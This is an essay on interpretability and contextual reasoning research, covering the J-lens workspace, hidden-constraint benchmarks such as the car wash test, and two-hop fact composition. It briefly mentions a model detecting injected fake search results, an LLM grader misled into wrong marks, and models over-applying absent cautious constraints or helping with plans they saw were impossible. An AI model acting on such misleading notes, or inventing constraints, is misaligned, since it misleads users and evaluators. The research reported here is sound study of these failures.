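In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have something like a workspace, although nobody had built one into them. They studied several Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called the activation, and updates it layer by layer. The last layer's activation determines which token comes next, but it is much harder to tell what the numbers in the middle layers represent.

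Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, translates a middle-layer activation into words that the model is disposed to say, either now or later. To build it, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in an activation h would alter the last-layer activation h′ at the same token and at every later one. They averaged the result over many positions in a thousand texts:

J = E[∂h′ / ∂h]

Each layer has its own J. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual final step gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Averaging over texts matters because, in a single text, the model's general readiness to say "spider" would be mixed up with the particular role spiders play in that text.

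The lens assigns each token a direction in the space of possible activations. The J-space consists of the activations you get by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, and it has meaningful content only from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the last layer.

The lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model says, so that effect is expected. Gurnee and colleagues were more surprised that the model also uses these directions to reason silently. When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its J-space contains "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed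 from 8 to 6.

### What changed when they changed the J-space

To test for broadcasting, they used one concept in several tasks. They took prompts about the capital, language and continent of France and made the same swap in the J-space for each, replacing "France" with "China". The model gave China's capital, language and continent. They then tried this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four tasks for each. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength.

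There were many failures, mostly where the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space, as with number words. The model may handle small numbers somewhere else, or represent them in a way that the lens, which has only one direction per token, doesn't capture.

The J-space seems to have a special role. In another experiment, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers split its representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside. They then swapped each part separately for that of another concept, keeping the swaps equal in size. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

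But much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. In one test, the model was given a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in its J-space. It said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. However, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

The researchers also deleted the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, the heaviest version of the deletion reduced its accuracy to almost zero, and its summaries, analogies and translations became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems fell far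 less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because the written text could hold the intermediate results.

The damage to ordinary text is the most interesting result for contextual understanding. The model remained fluent, but in some places it lost track of something it had inferred from the whole passage, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and wrote a more generic continuation. These are selected examples, but they suggest that the J-space carries part of the context the model uses to interpret each new word.

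### How much of a workspace it is

The J-space has a limited capacity, as the theory requires. While the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any one time. When the model read a list of animals, nearly the whole category appeared, including animals not yet listed, and they disappeared within a few words after the list switched to colours. The network also seems built to spread this content. Its middle layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small group of components copies them from one token to later ones. When the researchers switched those components off, the model's success at reporting a concept they had planted in it fell from 54% to 9%.

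Other parts of the theory are missing. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate specialists, and the broadcast passes forward through the layers once instead of circulating as it does in a brain.

Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the brain version of the theory, call the finding a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had objected that an early draft did not show all-or-none entry, where a content either gets into the workspace or stays out. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment in which they fed the model a blend of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about the point where the J-space begins to have content, the activation settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this and another added test point to a system with limited capacity, but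 say it is unclear whether its limits are like those of people.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026) agree that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, but they are not yet convinced that the set works as a unit, with shared machinery that controls what enters and where it goes. Some of these representations might serve arithmetic and others creative writing, each through its own mechanism. The wide influence of J-space directions doesn't settle this, because the lens selects directions for their influence. They also point out that the lens misses concepts without a single-token name, so the real capacity may be larger than it looks.

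Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Whether relevant knowledge gets in

The swaps are good evidence that a language model's knowledge is available across tasks. Claude can use one representation of France to answer questions about capitals, languages and continents, whereas Stockfish can use its knowledge only to play chess. A system needs this kind of connection to fit Simon's definition, but having the connection doesn't guarantee that the model will use its representation of France when it is relevant.

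Some of the experiments do involve selection. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own line in about the right place. It must have been keeping track of the length, but no number appeared in its J-space. When it was asked how long the lines were, it answered "46", and numbers appeared in its J-space while it read the same text. The task therefore affects what enters the J-space. But the question specified the information the model needed, so the model did not have to work out what was relevant, which is the hard part of Fodor's problem.

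In a few cases, relevant knowledge evidently entered the J-space without being asked for. When Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that a tester had fabricated, its J-space filled with words such as "fake" and "injection", although nobody had asked whether the results were genuine. In another example, the lens showed a model detecting a bug in code. These examples don't show how often relevant knowledge stays out, because Gurnee and colleagues did not count those cases. They also say that they have not identified the mechanism that admits a representation to the J-space, so the relevance score remains about as unexplained in Claude as Shanahan and Baars left it in the brain.

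The lens could help test directly why a model doesn't use a relevant fact. Suppose a model has information about a guest's peanut allergy but still suggests satay. If the lens never shows "allergy" in the model's J-space, the model probably failed to retrieve the fact, though the lens may have missed it. If the word does appear, the model retrieved the fact but failed to use it.

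## Noticing the unstated fact that decides the answer

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car, and asked whether he should walk or drive to the car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, even though he needed to bring the car (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*).

The question's hidden constraint, the unstated fact that decides the answer, is that the car has to be at the car wash. The assistants surely know this. When Jo put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the distance changed to 100 metres, it recommended walking in all 20 trials. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time. That follow-up is a broad hint but contains no new facts, so the model had the knowledge and failed to use it, like the cook who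 knew about the allergy and suggested satay. The question gives little help, because it states a distance that suggests walking and doesn't mention where the car is.

Winograd schemas were the best-known earlier test of this kind. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if the last word is "small", "it" means the suitcase. A reader has to use what they know about putting things into containers, because grammar doesn't settle which is meant. In 2012 Hector Levesque and two colleagues proposed a set of such sentences as a test of machine intelligence. By 2019 language models with extra training on similar sentences were getting about 90% of the test right. Two of the three proposers later accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that the machines had acquired common sense.

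The car wash question was harder for the models of early 2026. Wunderlich (2026) tested 53 of them for Opper, a company that sells access to such models, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. On a single try, 42 of the 53 wrongly chose walking. Over ten tries each, five models were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 were never right.

Some of the explanations were odd. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Perplexity's Sonar correctly recommended driving on the single try, but argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten later tries it made the same argument but recommended walking every time.

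The polling company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people for Wunderlich, and 71.5% correctly chose driving. They only had to press one of two buttons, so many probably answered without much thought. Even so, only seven of the 53 models did better.

### Changing the distance

A wrong answer doesn't reveal whether a model ignored the car altogether or merely gave it too little weight. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separated these possibilities by varying the distance. They used seven models with public weights, which let them read off the exact probability of each answer and compute a score:

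s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. At s = 5, for example, "walk" is about 150 times as likely as "drive". They calculated the score at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

If a model treated the presence of the car as a requirement, its car wash score would stay below zero at every distance, regardless of its coffee shop score. None of the seven models did this. In each, the car wash score fell with distance along much the same curve as the coffee shop score, but lower. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97.

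Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models, scored +13.8 for a coffee shop 10 metres away and +5.0 for a car wash at the same distance. The need for the car evidently affected the score, but not enough to change the answer from walking to driving. The model first favoured driving to the car wash at 200 metres, while GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, did so only at 3 kilometres.

The larger model in the same family, GPT-OSS-120B, was the only one of the seven to get the car wash right, but this was because it barely favoured walking to begin with. It scored only +0.9 for the coffee shop 10 metres away, where there was no reason to drive, so a modest effect from the constraint was enough to lower its car wash score to −2.1. Anyone who tested it only on the original question would have concluded that it understood the problem.

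These scores measure a model's immediate answer, because the researchers left it no room to write a chain of thought first. A model could also weigh the constraint against the distance and still always be right, if it gave the constraint enough weight. In similar tests about carrying a heavy purchase home and about a cheap shop that couldn't do the job, most of the models chose correctly at every distance or price tested, even though their scores still varied with distance or price. So weighing the constraint against other details is a problem mainly when the constraint has little influence compared with the tempting detail, as in the car wash test.

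### Five kinds of constraint

To find out how common the failure is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts that they call the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB. Of these, 142 are everyday questions in which a detail such as a short distance, a low price or a quick method suggests one answer and a hidden constraint requires another. The rest are variants and controls. They ran each prompt ten times on 14 models. Mean accuracy on the 142 questions was 84.2%, but it depended heavily on the kind of constraint:

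- Presence, where something has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash: 61.5%
- Procedure, where a step or time window matters, such as a shop being closed: 81.7%
- Scope, where the place doesn't offer the service, such as tyre repair at a petrol station: 83.9%
- Capability, where the means can't do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot: 91.0%
- Validity, where a precondition fails, such as driving on a flat tyre: 93.3%

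GPT-5.4 got 60.6% of its presence answers right, while Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, got only 29.4%. Accuracy also fell as the tempting detail got stronger. On the nineteen scenarios that came in three versions, the models averaged 84.3% when the detail was weak, 76.1% when moderate and 70.0% when strong.

It is unclear why presence is so much harder than the others. The reason may be that people rarely write that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, but often write about closed shops and flat tyres. Lenat started Cyc to supply the kind of facts that people rarely write down. But language models can state these facts when asked, so their rarity in text would explain at most why they have so little influence on the models' answers.

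### Taking the constraint away

A model can answer the car wash question correctly without considering the car, so a correct answer to these questions is weaker evidence than it looks. The model may tend to recommend the safer option, or it may have seen the famous question in its training data. One way to check is to ask whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. A model that took account of the car will now recommend walking, while one that always recommends driving will be wrong.

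CORE-100, the other benchmark in *The Model Says Walk*, applies this check to 100 scenarios. Each has an active version, in which the constraint holds, and a removed version, in which a small edit removes it. In one scenario the edit changes "couch" to "lamp", which is easy to carry. The two versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average. Five human raters judged every version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the better action in each version and the edit reversed their choice. Winograd schemas came in pairs for much the same reason.

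Let pA be how often a model picks the cautious action, such as driving, in the active versions, and pR how often it picks that action in the removed versions, where it is wrong. Li and colleagues define selectivity as the difference:

S = pA − pR

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action in practically every active trial, so its pA is 1.00. It also chose that action in 18% of the removed trials, so its selectivity is S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. A model that always chose the cautious action would have the same pA but a selectivity of zero, because removing the constraint would never change its answer. The researchers tested ten models, seven times on each version. The table shows four of them, along with the human raters and the hypothetical always-cautious model. S is calculated from the unrounded figures.

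| | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Always cautious | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Scoring only the active versions overstated how well all ten models did, because each model applied absent constraints more often than it missed real ones. It also ranked the models incorrectly. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the active versions but fourth on selectivity. It usually gave the cautious answer to both versions in 19 scenarios, and there were no scenarios in which it usually missed the constraint.

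DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the human raters is well within the margin of error. The human figure is somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to select the test scenarios. Still, the best models come close to careful people on this test, which would have been hard to predict from the car wash question.

Presence constraints were again the exception, with a pA of 0.73 across the ten models, compared with at least 0.92 for every other kind. In one scenario, the choice is between walking and driving across the street to have new tyres put on a car. The models chose driving only 46% of the time.

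Li and colleagues, who had used a language model to grade HOB, also found that notes given to such a grader can mislead it. They gave GPT-5.4 some CORE-100 answers to grade, along with a note on each scenario's hidden constraint. The note didn't apply to versions with the constraint removed, but GPT-5.4 followed it anyway and marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. Without the note, it graded all of the answers correctly. CORE-100 avoids this problem by requiring a choice between two fixed options, which a simple program can read.

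Grading is also a weakness of Oka's city-guide test of the frame problem. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, averaging 53.6 points out of 60, but ChatGPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, did all the grading. Oka hid the models' names from it, which helps, though a grader may still give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. The prompt also has no map, so answers can't be checked against a correct route, and the points mostly reflect how sensible ChatGPT-4o rated each answer.

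### Requests that cannot work

Sometimes the unstated fact rules out every answer the user seems to want. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a collection of 1,145 such requests. Each asks for help with a plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and includes numbers that invite a calculation. To pass, a model has to point out that the plan can't work and must not carry on as if it could.

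All 12 models that Wu and colleagues tested did badly. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of requests, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models were below 30%. Models fell into the trap more often when a request contained more numbers, which fits the HOB finding that they make more errors when the temptation is stronger.

These rates don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers tested candidate requests on a strong model and selected those it failed on. When the model spotted a trap too easily, they had the request rewritten to hide the trap better. They say SaliTrap is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate their frequency. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 date from April 2026, so the scores may not hold for later models.

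DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest selectivity on CORE-100, avoided only 14.4% of the traps in SaliTrap. The selection of hard items may explain part of the gap, but the tasks also differ. In CORE-100, a model only has to choose between two given actions, one of which is right. In SaliTrap, it has to reject the request, which the wording doesn't offer as an option. A model may be good at using a hidden fact to choose between two given actions and still rarely check whether a plan makes sense.

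Wu and colleagues also distinguish between missing a problem and recognising it but helping anyway. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, avoided the trap in 27.1% of the requests and missed it completely in 28.6%. In another 44.0%, it recognised the problem but still helped with the impossible plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 13.5% of requests.

Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked again in other ways. In one version, they dropped the task and asked only about the underlying fact, roughly whether a slotted spoon can hold water. Each model then gave a sound answer in more than 90% of the cases. They conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have.

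That is convincing for the cases they re-tested, but in all of those the model had already recognised the problem once. They didn't re-test the requests where a model had shown no sign of noticing anything, which made up 31.1% of the total for Claude Opus 4.7. That model very likely knows that spoons with holes leak, but the experiment doesn't rule out that lack of knowledge is sometimes the cause.

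### Looking for the fact inside the model

Another way to find out whether a model has registered a constraint is to look at its activations, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Claude. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. The probe had to tell from the activations alone whether a prompt was the version with or without the constraint. On scenarios it hadn't seen, it was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen and 88.0% for GPT-OSS, where guessing would give 50%.

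They then tested whether they could make the model use the fact. They copied the activation from the end of a prompt that stated the constraint outright, and inserted it in the same place while the model processed the ordinary version. In Qwen, this raised the odds of the right answer over the wrong one about 600-fold. The copied activation had little effect when the constraint was absent, which suggests that it wasn't simply carrying the answer "drive", since that should have pushed the model towards driving there too.

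The same operation changed almost nothing in GPT-OSS. Li, Krishnan and Padman infer that the model encodes the constraint but doesn't pass it on to whatever part of the computation makes the decision.

The probe is the weaker evidence, because it could have told the two versions apart using any feature on which they regularly differ, even one unlike "the car has to be there". The copying experiment shows more because it changes the answer, but so far it has worked in one model and failed in the other.

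### Prompts that seem to fix it

If a model already has the relevant knowledge, the right instructions might get the model to use it. Jo added various instructions and facts to the car wash question and ran each combination 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling the model that it was an expert adviser left its accuracy at 0%. Adding facts about the user, including that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway at home, raised accuracy to 30%, so the model still usually recommended leaving the car at home.

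A procedure called STAR, which people use to prepare for job interviews, helped most. It makes the model write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order, and it raised accuracy to 85% without any extra facts. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and in terms of the person in the three failures. Once it had written about moving the car, the rest of the answer could build on that. With STAR, the user's details and further background combined, the model was right every time.

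The success didn't carry over to a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the same procedure scored 100 out of 100 on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it was the main instruction in a ten-line prompt. It scored 0% with one user profile and 30% with another when it was part of the prompt of more than 60 lines that runs Jo's interview-coaching software.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before reasoning. One response opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, and ended by telling the user to drive. Jo's explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also told the model to act as a job candidate, so the prompts differed in more than length and order. The follow-up didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it's unclear how much STAR contributed to the perfect score. Both studies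 use one question and one family of models.

The results on CORE-100 are less encouraging. Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions the goal depends on, and break the goal down into the steps or resources it needs. Only one of the twelve combinations improved selectivity by more than chance could explain. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal down raised its selectivity by 0.04.

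Listing conditions raised the share of HOB prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. But on CORE-100 it made GPT-5.4 slightly less selective, because the model applied more constraints that weren't there. A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most prominent place or resource in the question was unavailable. With it, DeepSeek R1's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, but its accuracy on the active versions hardly changed, so testing only those versions would have missed the drop.

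The same doubt applies to SaliTrap, where Wu and colleagues report large gains from telling a model to check first whether a request is feasible. Every request in SaliTrap contains a trap, so the gains don't show whether the model has also begun to object to sensible plans.

Jo's result and the CORE-100 result may both be right. Sonnet 4.5 missed the constraint every time without help, so it had a lot of room to improve, whereas the four models on CORE-100 already caught most constraints and mainly erred by inferring ones that weren't there. Making a model write down its goal may well help it catch missed constraints without stopping it from inferring absent ones. A simple test would be to give Sonnet the STAR prompt and ask whether to walk or drive to the car wash for a gift card, an errand that doesn't require the car.

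## Combining facts a language model learned separately

The car wash question depends on one fact that the model already has. The man without a car has to combine several facts, such as his neighbour's Thursday drive and the time of his flight. A language model learns almost everything it knows from millions of separate documents, and it can know two facts well without being able to combine them.

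### How a model recalls one fact

When a language model processes the prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", each layer updates every token's activation in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP adds information stored in its weights during training. By the last token of the name, the activation represents the person and some of what the model knows about him. Later layers combine this with "mother", and the last layer makes "Lula" the most likely continuation. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites earlier research suggesting that a fact is stored mostly in the MLPs of a few neighbouring layers.

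So training doesn't create a link between Stevie Wonder and Lula that the model could follow from either end. It makes one output likely after one kind of input. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, show what this means in a one-layer model simple enough to analyse on paper. Its weights amount to a table W, with a row for everything a question can mention and a column for every possible answer. If a question mentions a name s and a relation r, the score of an answer y is

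score(y) = ½ W(s, y) + ½ W(r, y)

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the table entry W(Alice, Bob), but the answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on a different entry, W(Bob, Alice). Ma and colleagues prove that a model trained only on statements about husbands gives Alice exactly the same score as every other wife in the data.

### The reversal curse

The same thing happens in full-sized language models. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on sentences about invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. For some celebrities the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. The researchers then asked questions like "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" GPT-3 named the right person 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, and 0% of the time if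 the name had. When the name had come first, GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more paraphrases and extra examples in both orders made no difference.

"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real people. GPT-4 could name a famous person's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid identifying private people. GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, though.

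The reversal curse matters for contextual understanding because people often need to recall a fact in the opposite direction from the one in which they learned it. The man at his desk is thinking about the airport and needs to recall his neighbour, but he learned of the Thursday drive as a fact about the neighbour. Simon's Universal Knowledge Store can follow links backwards, so it doesn't have this problem.

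An early remedy was to train on every text twice, the second time backwards but with names left intact. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that this greatly improved reversals. Ma and colleagues found a method that takes less compute, which is to add sentences that contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". With these, a model with a billion weights went from almost no correct reversals to 50%. In the one-layer model, the new sentences force a positive entry from each name to itself. Training tends towards the simplest table that fits the data, which also has a positive entry from Bob to Alice. The proof assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites.

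It is doubtful whether such remedies give the model one fact that it can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several training methods and found that reversal worked only if training required the model to predict the name that normally comes first, as even the sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" does. The model's activations suggested that it had stored the two directions as separate entries.

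### Two facts and a middle term

Completing "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" requires two facts, that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and that his mother was Lula. Stevie Wonder is the middle term, which connects the two facts but doesn't appear in the prompt. Researchers call this a two-hop question. The question about the legs of the animal that spins webs was also a two-hop question, with "spider" as the middle term in Claude's J-space.

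With a chain of thought, the model first writes that the singer is Stevie Wonder, and then only has to say who his mother is.

Without a chain of thought, the model must combine the facts in a single pass through its layers. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", the early layers must produce an activation that represents Stevie Wonder by the last token of the song's title. The later layers must then use that activation as if the prompt had named him, and look up his mother. This can fail in several ways. The model may not retrieve Stevie Wonder at all. It may retrieve him after the layers that store the fact about his mother, and the computation can't return to those layers. Or it may retrieve him in a form that helps it produce the words "Stevie Wonder" but not look up facts about him.

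Sometimes a model stops halfway and gives the intermediate answer. The three small models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) typically made this mistake, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. They knew nearly all the individual facts but got only 11 or 12 of the 20 questions that combined them right on the first wording.

A right answer by itself is weak evidence that a model combined facts, because the model may have read a page that calls Lula the mother of the singer of "Superstition". To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internal workings or use facts that nobody has written about.

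### The experiments of 2024

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, examined the activations of three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on 45,595 two-hop prompts about real people and things. To test the first step, they changed a prompt about the singer of "Thriller" into one about the singer of "Superstition" and checked whether Stevie Wonder's name became more prominent in the activations. It did about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

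For the second step, they altered the activation to strengthen the middle term. In 60% of cases, this moved the model's predictions closer to the ones it makes when the prompt names that term, such as Stevie Wonder, outright. Both steps worked together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. For some types of question, both worked more than 80% of the time. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second. These figures measure traces of a process rather than correct answers, so a model could show the traces and still get its answer some other way.

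Balesni and colleagues used invented facts instead. One pair of facts was that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs. They always put the two facts in separate documents and worded each fact in 30 ways. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 pairs.

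With a chain of thought, the models did well. Without it, all four did no better than chance, although they knew the individual facts.

Balesni and colleagues then tried to fix the failure. They trained the first facts into the early layers of Llama and the second facts into later ones, so that the facts were stored in the right order, but accuracy stayed at chance. Wrong ordering could not have been the only problem anyway, because about half the pairs should then have been in the right order by luck and worked. They also added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the middle term. The model learned to represent it for the pairs it trained on but not for new ones.

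Llama did answer some of the combined questions correctly when the two facts had been in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught it that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked when that language came out. It answered such questions correctly about 20% of the time on average. Perfect combining would have given roughly 65%, because that is how often it correctly answered the corresponding questions about the real facts alone. The 20% can't come from memory, because the woman doesn't exist. Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one real fact made such a difference and did not settle why.

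### Practice with the second fact

A later experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, suggests a reason. They trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on made-up facts. The model saw every fact by itself, but only some of them as parts of combined questions. It could learn to answer new combined questions when it had seen the first fact only by itself, but not when it had seen the second fact only by itself, however long the training went on.

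Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the later layers getting little training in looking up facts. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the early layers already find the answer, and the later layers only turn it into output. In a two-hop question, the later layers have to look up the second fact themselves, starting from an activation. Their measurements fit this explanation. For single facts, a simple linear formula predicted the last layer's activation almost perfectly from the fifth layer's, which suggests that the layers in between did little else. The formula did much worse for two-hop questions.

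Their preferred fix is to run the same four layers twice, so that the second lookup uses the same weights as the first. The model could then combine every kind of fact they tested.

This could also explain why Llama did better with Scala than with Hay. People have written about Scala in thousands of documents, often without repeating its name in every sentence, so Llama's later layers had probably been trained to look up facts about it, whereas they had no such training for Hay's birthplace. That is a guess, since Zhang and colleagues used a far smaller model and symbols instead of sentences.

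Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found much the same with English text. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models got 97% of single facts right but could answer almost no questions that required combining facts, such as when somebody's closest friend was born. Adding training sentences that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy on new combined questions about those people to at most 78%, while accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1 or 2%.

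A model that had learned how to combine facts in general should have improved on the others too. Karmim and colleagues conclude that their model had only learned associations about particular people. Sentences that spelled out the middle term ("X's friend is Y, and Y was born in May") didn't help unless the training also included sentences that left it out. None of these models had more than 774 million weights. It is not yet known whether ordinary text, where related facts often appear close together, gives a large model enough of this kind of training.

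### Retests on larger models

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, with up to 2.8 trillion weights, with chain of thought switched off. They took chains of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and asked questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They counted a question only if the model knew each fact in the chain. They also dropped chains with a shortcut, such as a direct Wikidata link from the first item to the third.

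DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three of the large models, correctly answered 37% to 64% of the two-fact questions and at most 12% of the four-fact questions. When the facts were in the prompt, under invented names and mixed with 16 irrelevant chains of facts, the same models got every two-fact question right and at least 94% of the three-fact ones. But with the facts still in the prompt, Kimi got only 29% of the six-fact questions right, and the other two did no better.

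| Where the two facts were | Right without a chain of thought | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | no better than chance | Balesni and colleagues |
| One invented, one real | about 20% | Balesni and colleagues |
| Both real, from the model's original training | 37–64% | Detkov and colleagues |
| Both in the prompt | 100% | Detkov and colleagues |

The rows come from different models and different questions, so they don't show how much models improved between 2024 and 2026. The third row may include memorised answers, since a web page can state a connection that Wikidata lacks. But the gap between the last two rows is reliable, because both come from the same models, which knew all the facts.

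Models sometimes fail to combine facts even when all of them are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a list of the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but when asked for a point exactly two steps away, they were right only 9 to 40% of the time. This is harder than following one chain, because the model also has to exclude points that are only one step away.

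Language models of similar size can differ widely in how well they combine facts they know. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with 7 to 13 billion weights on the order of events, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. It counted only questions where the model consistently gave the correct date for each event across several wordings. Three models that knew the dates about equally well failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of the two-fact questions. The best, Qwen3-8B, had been trained with rewards for correct answers, and the worst, DeepHermes-3, had been trained to imitate written examples of reasoning. Each figure rests on about 20 questions, but the gap between 0% and 47% is too large for the small samples alone to explain. When questions required combining eight facts, every model failed at least three quarters of the time.

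### What chain of thought repairs

Yu and colleagues report that allowing a chain of thought cut these failures to between a third and a fifth of their previous level. The models could evidently combine many of the facts when they wrote out their reasoning.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) of Google DeepMind got further with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They taught it invented facts with the same structure as "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", then rewarded correct answers to train it to recall relevant facts in its chain of thought. On questions that join two facts, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its context window. It could also combine facts from a second set that had played no part in the reward training. An older method, which adds the conclusions themselves to the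 training documents, brought no improvement on that second set.

Pure reversals were still hard. In one test, the model had to name the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, after learning only from sentences that began with the diver's name. It couldn't get from the description to the name, so it replaced the backward lookup with a series of forward ones, going through the names it remembered and recalling who each person was. It listed many people who weren't divers, such as Cassidy Hammond, an architect, and Tessa Montgomery, who raced hoverboards.

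The method worked better than chance but much worse than having the documents in the context window. The model has to come up with the right name and correctly remember what that person did, and it often misremembered. The method also depends on having a short list. The man who needs a lift could go through his neighbours this way, but he couldn't go through everything he knows, which was Fodor's original objection.

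So a capable model can now usually answer a two-hop question about facts it knows well, as long as it can write out its reasoning and the question makes clear which facts to follow.

### Facts that no document states

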